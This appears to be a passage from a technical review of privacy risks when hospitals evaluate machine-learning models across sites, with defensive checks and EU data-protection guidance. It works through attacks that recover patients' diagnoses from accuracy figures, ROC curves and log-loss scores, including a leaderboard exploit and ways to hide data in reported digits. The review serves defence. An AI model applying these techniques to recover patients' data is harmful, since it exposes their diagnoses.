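Patients from groups with few records in the training data often face a higher privacy risk. Knolle and colleagues found that patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, accounted for more than twice as many of the most exposed 1 per cent of emergency department records as their share of the dataset would predict. Among the most exposed mammograms, those with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the model was trained to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings.

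Belonging to a small group only partly explains a patient's exposure. Askari and Golnari found that patients with many findings, or with images unlike anyone else's, tended to be more exposed. Exposure hardly depended on how clearly the images revealed a patient's age, sex or race. Removing much of that information left the attack just as effective, so it would not be a useful privacy defence for a hospital sharing its model.

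Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized* by training pairs of medical models that differed only by one added training record. They found memorisation in every combination of model and dataset they tested. The rarest class of patients was not the most memorised, so a hospital that checks only its rare diagnoses could miss some of its most exposed patients. Their score measures how much adding a record to the training data changes the model's error on that record. This is evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't mean that anyone can recover the image.

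### A health-record model with no clear membership signal

Some clinical models reveal less about their training patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, which is trained on sequences of diagnoses, treatments and laboratory results and can generate likely future events. In a comparison of 10,000 samples from its training and test patients, the training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

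This is encouraging, but the test was weaker than the X-ray tests. It scored each patient by the events to which the model gave the lowest probability, without using reference models to measure how hard that patient was to predict. It also compared the two groups as a whole, which can miss a few highly exposed individuals.

The same study shows how difficult it is to tell memorisation from good prediction. Given only demographic information, the model predicted infectious diseases such as HIV barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. Given the first 50 codes in a patient's record, it reached 0.74. A useful model should also improve with more history for patients it has never encountered, so the increase alone does not prove memorisation. In one case the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is medically sensible. In another it predicted alcohol abuse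 for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case as possible memorisation and suggest changing details such as the patient's age to see whether a suspicious prediction disappears. If it does, that would suggest the model memorised one person instead of learning a general pattern.

### Extracting text from finished models

Language models can reproduce whole passages from their training data. An attacker can generate large amounts of text and look for passages to which the target model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that rare and unique sequences are especially vulnerable, and that memorisation can happen without overfitting.

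*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example with real patient records. The researchers trained language models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to help with diagnosis. The models improved at diagnosis, but they also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details covered by US privacy law. When the researchers read 200 outputs, they found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive content, such as stigmatising diagnoses and family relationships.

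The 3,192 figure counts pieces of information, not patients, and one record can contain several. The models reproduced more when they were given longer pieces of text to continue, so already having part of a record helps an attacker. Some memorised text is harmless. Of 400 memorised passages that Li and colleagues checked from a model trained on clinical guidelines, 192 were copies of the same website disclaimer. Even so, hospitals should treat a language model trained on clinical notes as if it contained some of those notes. Further training may not remove them, since up to 87 per cent of the content memorised in an earlier stage of medical training remained after later training on new tasks.

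### The 97 to 99 per cent figure from FedGAN

In *FedGAN*, Kamran, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report a much more alarming result, membership inference with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 1.0. They divided about 10,000 retinal images among three to ten simulated clinics and trained a generative adversarial network, a model that produces synthetic images. For the attack, they trained a classifier to distinguish real training images from the synthetic ones.

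That attack is not membership inference, because a membership test has to compare real images used in training with real images left out of it, and the attack has no such control group. Its classifier could score 99 per cent just because the synthetic images looked fake, which they probably did, since they scored poorly on the study's own measure of image quality. Memorisation would also lower the classifier's accuracy rather than raise it. A generator that had memorised its training images perfectly would produce exact copies, and accuracy would fall to 50 per cent.

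The claimed success rate of 97 to 99 per cent conflicts with another figure in the study. Kamran and colleagues estimate a privacy budget (ε) of about 1, based on how easy the images were to tell apart. A true differential privacy guarantee at that level would limit a membership attack to about 73 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. The claimed rate therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the generator leaks information about its training patients, and even less about the diagnostic models that hospitals usually exchange in cross-site evaluation.

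## What evaluation results reveal about test patients

A hospital that returns only evaluation results is still sending numbers computed from its patients' diagnoses. One such number usually reveals very little about any patient. The risk comes from combining it with other information, such as a second result, other patients' records or a copy of the model.

### Comparing two releases

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 20 patients and reports 17 correct answers, an accuracy of 0.850. It then adds one patient, repeats the test and reports 0.857, which is 18 out of 21. An error on the new patient would have lowered the accuracy to 17 out of 21, or 0.810, so the model must have classified that patient correctly.

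In general, if the accuracy is $a_1$ on $n$ patients and $a_2$ after one more joins, then

$$(n+1)\,a_2 - n\,a_1$$

is 1 if the model was right about the new patient and 0 if it was wrong.

A coordinator that holds the model and knows a patient's inputs, such as a scan or laboratory results, can run the model itself. If the model predicts a disease and the coordinator knows that the prediction was correct, it can infer that the patient has the disease. If the diagnosis is yes-or-no, a wrong prediction reveals just as much, because the coordinator can reverse it. With three or more possible diagnoses, a wrong prediction only rules one out.

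The attack depends on several assumptions, and a hospital can break it by removing any one of them.

| What the coordinator needs | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Exact figures and the number of patients behind them | Coarse rounding or added noise |
| Two tests that differ by one patient | A fixed test set, or additions in large batches |
| This hospital's own figures | Releasing only a total over several hospitals whose test sets also change |
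| The new patient's identity | Not revealing who joined the test set or when |
| The patient's inputs | Keeping records inside the hospitals that treat the patient |
| The model and its threshold | Keeping the weights from the coordinator and not letting it query the model |

Rounding has to be coarse to hide the exact number of correct answers. Three decimal places are enough to work it out for a test set of up to about 1,000 patients, and two are enough for up to about 100.

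Batches also have to be fairly large. If the hospital adds five patients and the model gets all five right, the coordinator learns the result for each of them. A model with 85 per cent accuracy gets every patient right in about 44 per cent of batches of five and 4 per cent of batches of 20.

The coordinator usually won't have the patient's inputs, but another hospital might. If that hospital scanned the patient before referring them and later received the model for its own tests, it would need only the two figures. The same calculation works when a patient withdraws consent and the testing hospital repeats the test without them.

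*Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* argues for judging a release by how much information someone must combine before it gives them a new fact about a person. It describes an attacker who knows that someone took part, identifies their row in the data, learns something new about their health and could realistically use it to harm them. By that standard, the attack on evaluation results is narrow, because it requires six conditions at once. But a hospital that retests after every new patient and reports exact figures meets two of those conditions itself.

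### Reading diagnoses from a ROC curve

An exact ROC curve contains far more information than an accuracy figure. From the highest prediction score to the lowest, the curve moves one step up for each patient with the disease and one step right for each patient without it. For the ten patients in the first section's example, the steps are up, up, right, up, right, right, up, right, right, right. The curve therefore lists the patients' diagnoses in order of score, without their names.

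Matthews and Harel (2013), in *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues related to publication*, showed how someone with an exact ROC curve and part of the data behind it could recover information about the missing patients. They simulated the results of a diagnostic test, drew the curve, and tried to reconstruct the patients missing from a subset of the data. They recovered every missing patient's disease status exactly, and the rank of each missing test score but not its value.

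Suppose an attacker knows the scores and diagnoses of all ten patients except the one who scored 0.60. The curve has four steps up, but the nine known patients account for only three, so the missing patient has the disease. The extra step comes between the healthy patients at 0.70 and 0.45, so the missing score lies between those two values. The attacker can work this out without the patient's inputs or the model.

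Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, describe a simpler version, which they call extreme but illustrative. The attacker knows the whole test set except one label, tries each possible label and checks which one produces the published curve. In the ten-patient example, the AUC alone would be enough to reveal the missing label, because it is 20/24 (0.83) if the patient at 0.60 has the disease and 17/21 (0.81) if not.

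*Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) describes a simulation by Matthews and Harel in which the attacker already knew the labels of 90 out of 100 patients. Few outsiders would know that much of a test set, but a large hospital in a federation may come close from its own records. If it supplied 900 of the 1,000 patients behind a pooled curve, it could remove its own patients' steps from the curve and see the diagnoses of the other 100 in order of score, though it still wouldn't know who they were.

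The attacker may not need a table of exact values either. In *Examining statistical disclosure issues involving digital images of ROC curves* (2015), Matthews and Harel started with only a picture of the curve and varied how much of the data the attacker already had. Whether a picture is enough depends largely on the number of patients. With 50 sick patients, each step up is 2 per cent of the graph's height and easy to see, but with 5,000 it is 0.02 per cent, too small to see in an ordinary figure.

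Most published curves reveal less than this. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed 51 studies of medical imaging and found only four that showed a ROC curve with its underlying data points. Most of the others that included curves showed only smoothed ones, which hide the individual steps. The coordinator of a federated test may receive exact counts at hundreds of thresholds, which would reveal more than journal readers usually see. Adding noise can blur the steps, and *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* found that noise distorts the curve less as the dataset grows.

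### Repeated results in machine learning contests

The clearest demonstrations of what repeated results can reveal come from contests in which entrants submit predictions for a hidden test set and receive a score. Each exact score gives information about the hidden labels, and entrants can control what they learn by choosing which predictions to submit.

Many contests use log-loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to the true answer. For $N$ patients with labels $y_i$ (1 for disease, 0 for none) and predicted risks $p_i$, it is

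$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021), Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues choose predictions so that one score reveals several labels. Their example has five patients and assigns them the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. A patient with prime $q$ gets a predicted risk of $q/(1+q)$, so the five predictions are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. Suppose the second, third and fifth patients have the disease. The probability that these predictions give to the true labels is

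$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{11}{12} = \frac{165}{6912}$$

and the log-loss is 0.747. The attacker knows the denominator, 6,912, and can work back from the log-loss to the numerator, 165. The only way to write 165 as a product of primes is 3 × 5 × 11, which identifies the three sick patients. Here the attack would work even if the organiser rounded the log-loss to 0.75, because no other combination of the five primes gives a score that rounds to that figure.

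Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, had already carried out a similar attack on a real contest on the website Kaggle. Entrants had to sort images from cervical cancer screening into three categories. The first stage had 512 test images, and entrants could get the exact log-loss over all of them up to five times a day.

For most of the attack, Whitehill worked on six images at a time. He gave every other unsolved image a one-third chance of being in each category. Those images added the same amount to the log-loss whatever their labels were, so he could subtract it. Six images with three categories have 729 possible sets of labels, and he chose predictions that would give each set a different score. His program tried all 729 and kept the one whose score matched the log-loss he was given.

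After fewer than 100 submissions, he had all 512 labels and a perfect score, and ranked fourth of 848 entrants without training a model. At five submissions a day, this takes about 20 days. The final ranking used a larger test set, and he fell to 225th.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested their attack on two public medical datasets, one with 569 tumours labelled benign or malignant and one with 306 patients labelled by whether they survived. They recovered every label without using any of the patients' other data. This took about one submission for every five records, which was 114 submissions for the first dataset and 62 for the second. A single submission was much less effective, because ordinary computer arithmetic isn't precise enough to separate hundreds of labels at once.

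A little noise doesn't stop these attacks. In simulations by Aggarwal and colleagues, one submission still revealed 12 labels when the reported score could be off by up to 0.01, and six when it could be off by up to 1. They suggest randomly changing some test labels before computing the score, or computing it on a randomly chosen part of the test set. Using the same hidden part every time isn't enough, because Whitehill also worked out an attack for that case and demonstrated it in simulation.

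A follow-up by the same group, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), extends the attack to other measures, including squared error, the basis of the Brier score. Hospitals can combine Brier scores exactly by sending sums, but an exact sum is open to the same attack if someone other than the hospital chose the predictions.

AUC is harder to exploit because it depends only on the order of the scores. Whitehill's 2015 paper gives an example with four patients who score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the patients who scored 0.9 and 0.5 must be the only ones with the disease, because no other set of diagnoses gives that AUC. A perfect AUC of 1 would reveal less, since three sets of diagnoses fit it.

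In a larger example, an attacker knows that a test set has 55 sick patients and 45 healthy ones, and that a model's AUC on it is 0.985. There are 2,475 sick-healthy pairs, so the model ordered only about 37 of them wrongly. If any of the 17 highest-scored patients were healthy, at least 39 sick patients would score below that patient, which is more errors than the AUC allows. All 17 must be sick, and by the same reasoning the seven lowest-scored patients must be healthy. The attacker would probably have guessed these labels anyway but now knows them for certain.

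Recovering every label from an AUC quickly becomes impractical as the test set grows. Whitehill proved that the number of label sets that fit a given AUC increases exponentially with the size of the test set. His simulation of a more general attack used only 16 cases.

### From contests to hospitals

Hospitals are harder to attack than contests because a contest entrant can usually choose the prediction for each row, whereas a hospital produces the predictions itself by running a model. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* shows that an attacker can hide chosen predictions inside a neural network that ignores its input. But if a hospital ran such a network on each patient separately, every patient would get the same prediction, and the log-loss would reveal only how many of them had the disease.

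A model that singles out one patient would be more dangerous. Suppose a model owner knows a patient's exact inputs and submits two versions of an ordinary model that differ only in their prediction for that patient. The hospital tests both on the same patients. If the second version gets one more correct answer, its prediction for that patient was right, and the owner learns the diagnosis. Fixing the test set doesn't prevent this, because the owner changes the model instead. The hospital could refuse to test near-identical models or limit how many models each owner may submit.

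None of these papers reports an attack on a working hospital federation. The nearest case is Whitehill's contest, which used real medical images but let him submit predictions directly and returned exact scores. The lack of reported attacks is only weak reassurance, because subtracting one result from another leaves no trace at the hospital.

### Why prediction scores reveal more

Prediction scores give an attacker information about each patient without working backwards from a total. In *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), Sun, Yang and colleagues measured how well someone could guess labels from scores alone. They used Criteo advertising data, where a positive label means a user responded to an advert. Of the 100 records with the highest scores, 79 were positive, compared with about 26 per cent of all 458,407 records.

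| Highest-scored records | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 100 | 79 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 7,519 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 52,268 | 52% |
| All 458,407 | 117,317 | 26% |

This result is not clinical evidence, because the share of correct guesses depends on how good the model is and how common the condition is, and both could be very different in a hospital. The participants had also shuffled the scores before sending them, so the server could not tell which record each one belonged to. Sun and colleagues treat the scores as non-sensitive in that paper because advertisers already share them to set prices, but patients have not agreed to have their scores shared.

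Shuffling protects patients less if the recipient also has the model. A score such as 0.81374 may be unique in the test set, so a recipient who has a patient's inputs can compute that patient's score and look for it in the list. A match strongly suggests that the patient was in the test set. If the hospital sent diagnoses alongside the scores, the match also reveals the patient's diagnosis.

Counts can also expose scores if the thresholds are close together. Sun and colleagues point out in their DPAUC paper that any change in the counts between neighbouring thresholds means someone's score lies between them. If true positives rise by one between thresholds of 0.82 and 0.81 and false positives stay the same, exactly one patient scored in that range, and that patient has the disease. Narrower histogram bins make a pooled AUC more accurate, but they also make a single hospital's counts more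 revealing.

### Ranking what a hospital might release

The ten-patient example gives a rough way to compare releases. Suppose an attacker has the model and every patient's inputs, and so knows all ten scores but none of the diagnoses. Before the hospital releases anything, there are 1,024 possible sets of diagnoses. The table lists the releases from riskiest to safest, with the number of possible sets that remain after each one.

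| Release | Possible sets of diagnoses left |
|---|---|
| Each patient's score and diagnosis | 1 |
| Full ROC curve | 1 |
| Counts at thresholds of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 | 6 |
| Counts at a threshold of 0.50 | 24 |
| Accuracy at that threshold, rounded to 0.8 | 45 |
| Nothing | 1,024 |

Patient-level scores are riskier to release than the full curve because an attacker needs less to exploit them. Someone who has one patient's inputs can search for that patient's row, whereas a curve without its thresholds shows only how patients with and without the disease are ordered by score. Even without diagnoses, the scores can reveal who was in the test set and who probably has the disease.

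Six combinations of who has the disease fit the counts at three thresholds, but some patients have the same status in all six. Both patients who scored above 0.75 must have the disease, and the three who scored below 0.25 must not. With the counts at 0.50 alone, the attacker can't be certain about anyone.

This ranking applies to a single release. Whitehill needed only one number per submission, and after about 100 submissions he had every label. A single rounded figure can also reveal every label if the model made no errors. If a hospital reports 20 correct answers out of 20, anyone who has the model and a test patient's inputs can run the model to learn that patient's diagnosis.

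### Small groups, rare conditions and subgroups

All these risks grow as the number of patients shrinks. Baykara and colleagues note that small test sets are common in medicine, and that hospitals with few test patients benefit most from evaluating a model together. The separate results of these hospitals therefore also reveal the most about their patients.

Results from a large test set can still reveal information about a patient if the condition is rare. If only one of a hospital's 5,000 test patients has the disease, counts at many thresholds narrow down that patient's score. Anyone with the model could then compare that score with the scores the model gives to people they suspect are the patient.

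Reporting results by subgroup divides patients into even smaller groups. Suppose a hospital has 200 test patients and reports results for each combination of sex, five age bands and four ethnic groups. The 40 groups will average five patients each. If 5 per cent of the patients have the disease, only ten are sick, so most groups will have one sick patient or none. Even a group with none reveals that every test patient in it is free of the disease.

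Readers can also compare results within a single report, by subtracting a subgroup from the total, much as they could compare two releases. If a model is right about 18 of 21 patients overall and 17 of the 20 adults, it was right about the one child. A minimum group size would stop the hospital from reporting the child's result separately, but readers could still work it out by subtraction unless the hospital also checked the differences between groups.

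This conflict matters because hospitals use subgroup results to find out whether a model fails for older patients or for one ethnic group. Some researchers compromise by rounding the counts they release. *Are there ethnic and religious variations in uptake of bowel cancer screening*, a study of 1.7 million people in Scotland, analysed exact numbers but rounded the released counts to the nearest five. Rounding hardly matters for large groups, but it works badly for a test set of 20. In the first example, 17 out of 20 would become 15 out of 20, and 18 out of 21 would become 20 out of 20. The reported accuracy would rise from 0.75 to 1.00, which greatly exaggerates the change and still reveals that the model classified the new patient correctly.

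## Checks a hospital makes before running a model and releasing results

In a federated test, a hospital runs someone else's software on its patient records and sends out numbers the software helped produce. The hospital can check the software before running it and the numbers before releasing them. Neither check needs special cryptography, and the hospital can do most of the checking without trusting the coordinator.

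### Running a model from outside

Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so opening a model file can run an attacker's code before the hospital has tested the model on any patient data. FLARE 2.0 used pickle to transfer data between the coordinator and the sites, which NVIDIA says caused some concern.

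FLARE now uses its own format, FOBS, which also had a flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), from the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that a malicious FOBS message might run code on the receiving machine. The flaw affects versions before 2.7.2 and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar problem in another NVIDIA toolkit, where opening a malicious model file could run code. NVIDIA has released updates, but hospitals have to install them.

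Formats such as safetensors are safer because they store only named arrays of numbers. If the model uses a standard network design, the hospital can load the numbers into its own trusted copy of the code. The owner of an unusual model has to supply the code too, usually as a script or a container. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* acknowledges that researchers' own code "could be a big concern to many organizations", even when they trust FLARE itself.

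A cautious hospital could run such a container like this:

1. Check its digital signature, which shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't show that the code is harmless.
2. Start it with no network connection and let it read only the test patients' inputs, not their diagnoses.
3. Accept one prediction score per patient, in a fixed format, and discard everything else the container writes.
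4. Compare the scores with the diagnoses using metric code that the model owner did not write.
5. Round the results and apply the hospital's release rules.

Steps 3 to 5 matter because code in a container without a network connection can still hide a message in its results. Suppose the model owner's code reports an accuracy of 0.85019640312. The first three decimals could be the true accuracy and the other eight a patient's date of birth, 12 March 1964. If the hospital calculates the accuracy itself and rounds it to 0.850, the released result doesn't contain the date.

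A malicious model could still leak a little information through its predictions, for example by flagging exactly 64 patients to signal that a particular patient is 64 years old. If the hospital releases counts at 100 thresholds, the model could leak much more. Restarting the model for each patient makes this harder, because the model can't coordinate its predictions across patients, but the test takes longer.

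### A subgroup of three patients

Release rules cover results that are genuine but reveal too much. The most common rule is to withhold figures for groups below a minimum size. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 203 patients and refuses to release results for any group of fewer than five. Three of the patients are aged 90 or over, so it refuses a request for that group. But if it releases counts of the model's errors for all patients and for patients under 90, the requester can subtract one from the other to get the count for the three oldest.

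| Group | Patients | With the disease | Correct predictions | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 41 | 172 | Yes |
| Under 90 | 200 | 38 | 171 | Yes |
| 90 and over | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the third. All three of the oldest patients have the disease, so anyone who knows that a 93-year-old neighbour was in the test can work out the neighbour's diagnosis without the model or any medical records.

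The rule fails because it checks how many patients each figure covers, not how many account for the difference between two figures. The DataSHIELD method of Schalk and colleagues uses a similar rule, which lets a site share an aggregate if it comes from at least $q$ values. Both totals here would pass with $q$ as high as 200.

A hospital can prevent this by leaving the hidden patients out of the total. The guidance for researchers using OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records, is to hide counts of seven or fewer and then recalculate the row and column totals (*Applying statistical disclosure control*). The first row would then show 200 patients, 38 of them with the disease, and nobody could work out the hidden counts by subtraction. However, the overall result would no longer cover the three oldest patients.

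Recalculating a table to hide a small count doesn't help if an earlier report already contains the original total. Duke University's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements* for shared health data therefore forbid releases that let readers work out a small count by combining tables, figures or manuscripts. To follow such a rule, a hospital needs a log of everything it has released. Forty earlier releases make 780 pairs to compare, and an attacker can also combine three or more releases.

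Rounding often helps. If the hospital rounded to the nearest five, it would report 40 sick patients out of 205 and 40 out of 200, which wrongly suggests that nobody in the oldest group has the disease. But if the true numbers of sick patients were 43 and 40, it would report 45 and 40. A reader who knew the rounding rule could tell that the larger number was at least 43 and the smaller at most 42, so at least one of the oldest patients must be sick.

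Preventing overlapping requests is simpler. The hospital can choose a few subgroups before the test, put each patient in exactly one, and release the results once. This frustrates researchers who think of a new subgroup later, but the hospital can review their requests individually.

### Choosing the minimum

Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, calls the choice of threshold an unsolved problem. Ten is common for national statistics and research outputs, but OpenSAFELY's rule amounts to a minimum of eight and DataSHIELD's usual default is three.

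Setting a high minimum for the counts a hospital can release may hide the figures a clinic most needs. If a model finds 48 of 50 sick patients, it misses two, and a minimum of five would hide that number. The hospital would also have to withhold the sensitivity of 0.96 if readers knew there were 50 sick patients, since they could then calculate how many the model missed. This happens more often with better models because they make fewer errors.

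A count of zero can also reveal whether patients are sick, but Duke permits zeros and DataSHIELD's minimum applies only to counts above zero. In the first section's ten-patient example, a minimum of three would block the counts at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.50 because they include ones and twos. The counts at 0.25 are 4, 0, 3 and 3, so they would pass. But the zero means that the model missed no sick patients at that threshold, so anyone with the scores learns that the three patients below it are healthy.

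### DataSHIELD's automatic checks

DataSHIELD applies its rules by software. Researchers send commands to a hospital's server, and functions on the server refuse to return results that break the hospital's limits. DataSHIELD's *Disclosure control*, an archived guide, gives these defaults:

| Limit | Usual default |
|---|---|
| Smallest non-zero count in a table | 3 |
| Smallest subset of patients | 3 |
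| Most parameters in a regression model | 33% of the number of patients |
| Longest text in a checked command argument | 80 characters |
| Least noise added to values returned one by one | Variance equal to 25% of the data's own |

The limit on parameters stops a researcher from fitting a model so flexible that it nearly reproduces the records. With 1,000 patients, a model may have up to 330 parameters. The limit on text makes it harder to hide malicious code in a command.

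Hospitals can change these limits. The guide says that a minimum of one, which is no limit, may be necessary for rare diseases. That makes research possible but removes the protection from patients who are among the easiest to identify.

A refusal can also reveal information. The software tests in DataSHIELD's *test disc ds.table* (2023) check for an error message saying that at least one cell has a non-zero count below three. A researcher who requests a table and gets this message learns that some cell contains one or two patients. A vaguer message would reveal less but make honest mistakes harder to fix.

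DataSHIELD has a stricter mode that blocks 17 commands, many of which select, combine or rearrange records. These commands are useful for preparing data, but they can also create the overlapping groups needed for subtraction. The default "permissive" mode leaves them available. Another weakness is that DataSHIELD expects each function to carry out the checks itself, so a hospital that installs an add-on is relying on its author to include them.

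In addition to the software's safeguards, organisations must accept DataSHIELD's terms of use and obtain ethics approval before they can take part in an analysis, according to Scheibner and colleagues. A researcher who deliberately reconstructs a small group's data could therefore lose access if caught.

### FLARE's filters and site policies

FLARE gives hospitals a place to put such checks but leaves most of the choices to them. NVIDIA's *Data Privacy Protection* describes four points at which a filter can inspect or change a message:

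- at the coordinator, before a task goes out
- at the hospital, before the task runs
- at the hospital, before the result leaves
- at the coordinator, when the result arrives

The last of these can't protect a hospital from the coordinator, because the result has already left.

Researchers can include filters in a job, but they have little reason to protect a hospital's data if doing so makes their own results worse. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* therefore lets each hospital's administrator set filters in a file named `privacy.json`. The file divides work into scopes, such as "public" for open datasets and "private" for patient records, each with its own filters. A job that names no scope uses the hospital's default. The hospital's FLARE software rejects a job if it names a scope that isn't in the file, or if it names none and the hospital has no default.

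Most importantly, FLARE applies no privacy controls if a hospital never writes this file. The installation package includes only a sample. NVIDIA says that no central authority can override a site's security decisions, but this only helps hospitals that have made such decisions.

The sample policy isn't enough for evaluation. One filter adds noise to minimum and maximum values, and others are meant for model weights. None checks how many patients an accuracy figure is based on. Administrators can install their own code, so a hospital can add a filter that enforces a minimum patient count, rounds the results and rejects anything in an unexpected format.

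The hospital's filters run before the job's filters, so the researcher's code may be the last to handle a result before it leaves the hospital. A hospital that accepts custom filters should check them as carefully as the model. FLARE can check for unsafe components before a job starts, and its audit logs record users' commands and job events across sites.

Those filters act on task results, but logs can also carry information out of the hospital. According to NVIDIA, FLARE has been able to stream logs to the coordinator during a job since version 2.8.0. This helps with remote troubleshooting, which took weeks in the FeTS challenge, but if a script prints a patient's record when it fails, streaming could send that record out within seconds. Sites can control the streaming, and a hospital running unfamiliar code should probably turn it off.

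### MedPerf's approvals and smart contracts

MedPerf relies more on hospital staff, who approve each run and each release of results. They can notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as two nearly identical models from the same owner, but only if they have a record of earlier runs for comparison.

Manual approval takes time. A test as large as FeTS, with 41 models and 32 sites, could need 1,312 approvals just to run the models. MLCommons says MedPerf's current data-use policy is in effect hard-coded into this workflow, which gives hospitals full control but doesn't scale well.

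MLCommons, Intel and the University of Notre Dame have built a proof of concept that would automate part of a hospital's decision about whether to allow a test. It uses a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed rules. The hospital creates a contract linked to its dataset and places the data in a protected area of a processor. When someone asks to test a model, the contract and the protected area verify each other, and the test then runs only if the request meets the hospital's policy.

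The contract could handle routine decisions well, such as allowing only certain benchmarks or a limited number of runs, but it can apply only the rules that someone thought to write. MLCommons says the data never leave the protected area, which may be on the hospital's premises or in the cloud. If a hospital chooses the cloud, its records leave the building, and it has to rely on the hardware to keep them secret.

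### Checking a local model before it leaves

In FLARE's standard cross-site evaluation, a hospital releases its own model as well as results. Staff can spot a cell with two patients in a table of counts, but most models, including neural networks, are too complex to check by hand, so failing to see a problem is no evidence that the model is safe. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) makes this point about trusted research environments, secure systems in which researchers analyse confidential data and staff check whatever the researchers want to take out.

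The SACRO project in the UK builds tools for these checkers. Its 2022 paper, *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs*, covers tables, plots and statistical models, and aims to assist human checkers instead of replacing them. DARE UK's *Evaluation of Automated Output Checking and Artificial Intelligence AI Model Risk Assessment* (2023) contrasts this approach with DataSHIELD's strict automatic rules. A human checker can allow a small count that is harmless in context, but deciding this takes judgement and time.

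*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a package for checking machine learning models. Its first set of checks covers how a researcher plans to train a model. With default settings, a decision tree can keep dividing patients until a final group contains only one person, which creates the small-count problem within the model. The environment's staff set a minimum group size in a file that researchers can't edit, and the software warns anyone who goes below it. It also detects when a researcher changes the settings after training to make a risky model look safe.

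The second set of checks consists of attacks on the finished model. One is a membership inference test that strongly favours the attacker, who learns from the model's outputs for the actual training and test patients. A real attacker would know much less, so Smith and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on the risk.

Another test removes one value from a patient's record, such as whether they smoke, and tries every possible answer to see which makes the model most confident. Some guesses will be right because smoking really does go with certain diseases. SACRO-ML therefore compares training patients with test patients:

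$$\text{Risk ratio} = \frac{\text{share of training records guessed correctly}}{\text{share of test records guessed correctly}}$$

If the attack succeeds on 12 per cent of training records and 8 per cent of test records, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 counts as a leak, because the model reveals more about the patients it learned from than about similar people. Staff get a report of the findings and decide whether to release the model.

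These tests would suit a hospital about to take part in cross-site evaluation, but the hospital has to finish them before the run begins, because FLARE gives a site only 10 minutes to supply its local model. The tests use the model's predictions, whereas the other hospitals will receive its weights, so a good result rules out some obvious problems but doesn't prove that the weights are safe to share. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* says such checking is still a specialist activity with many unresolved issues, and few hospitals are likely to have the specialists.

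### When a model or a result is still personal data

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applies to information about anyone who is identified or identifiable, but not to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on applying the law. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) says that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training patients' data from it, or obtain those data by querying it, using means they are reasonably likely to use.

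That condition has to hold for every person in the training data, so a low average success rate for attacks is not enough if a few patients remain highly exposed, as some did in Knolle and colleagues' tests. The EDPB also says an assessment should consider direct access to the model, which hospitals get when they exchange weights.

Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (September 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered comments that a banking authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court ruled that such data are not automatically personal for every recipient. But the authority still had to tell the commenters about the transfer, because that duty depended on whether the authority itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

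For a federation, this means a model could be anonymous for a distant company but personal data for a neighbouring hospital that treats some of the same patients. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that applies the ruling, adds several conditions. If a coordinator works only on a hospital's instructions, whether the data is personal depends on whether the hospital could identify the patients. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who could identify the patients, the data may be personal for the recipient too. A contract that forbids re-identification helps but doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

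The draft also says that totals can relate to individuals if someone can work backwards from them. It suggests producing a result with and without a person's record to see whether an inference depends on that record. The total of 41 sick patients out of 203 would probably be anonymous on its own, but the two totals together would be much harder to defend as anonymous because they reveal three people's diagnoses. The EDPB opened the draft to public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version could differ.

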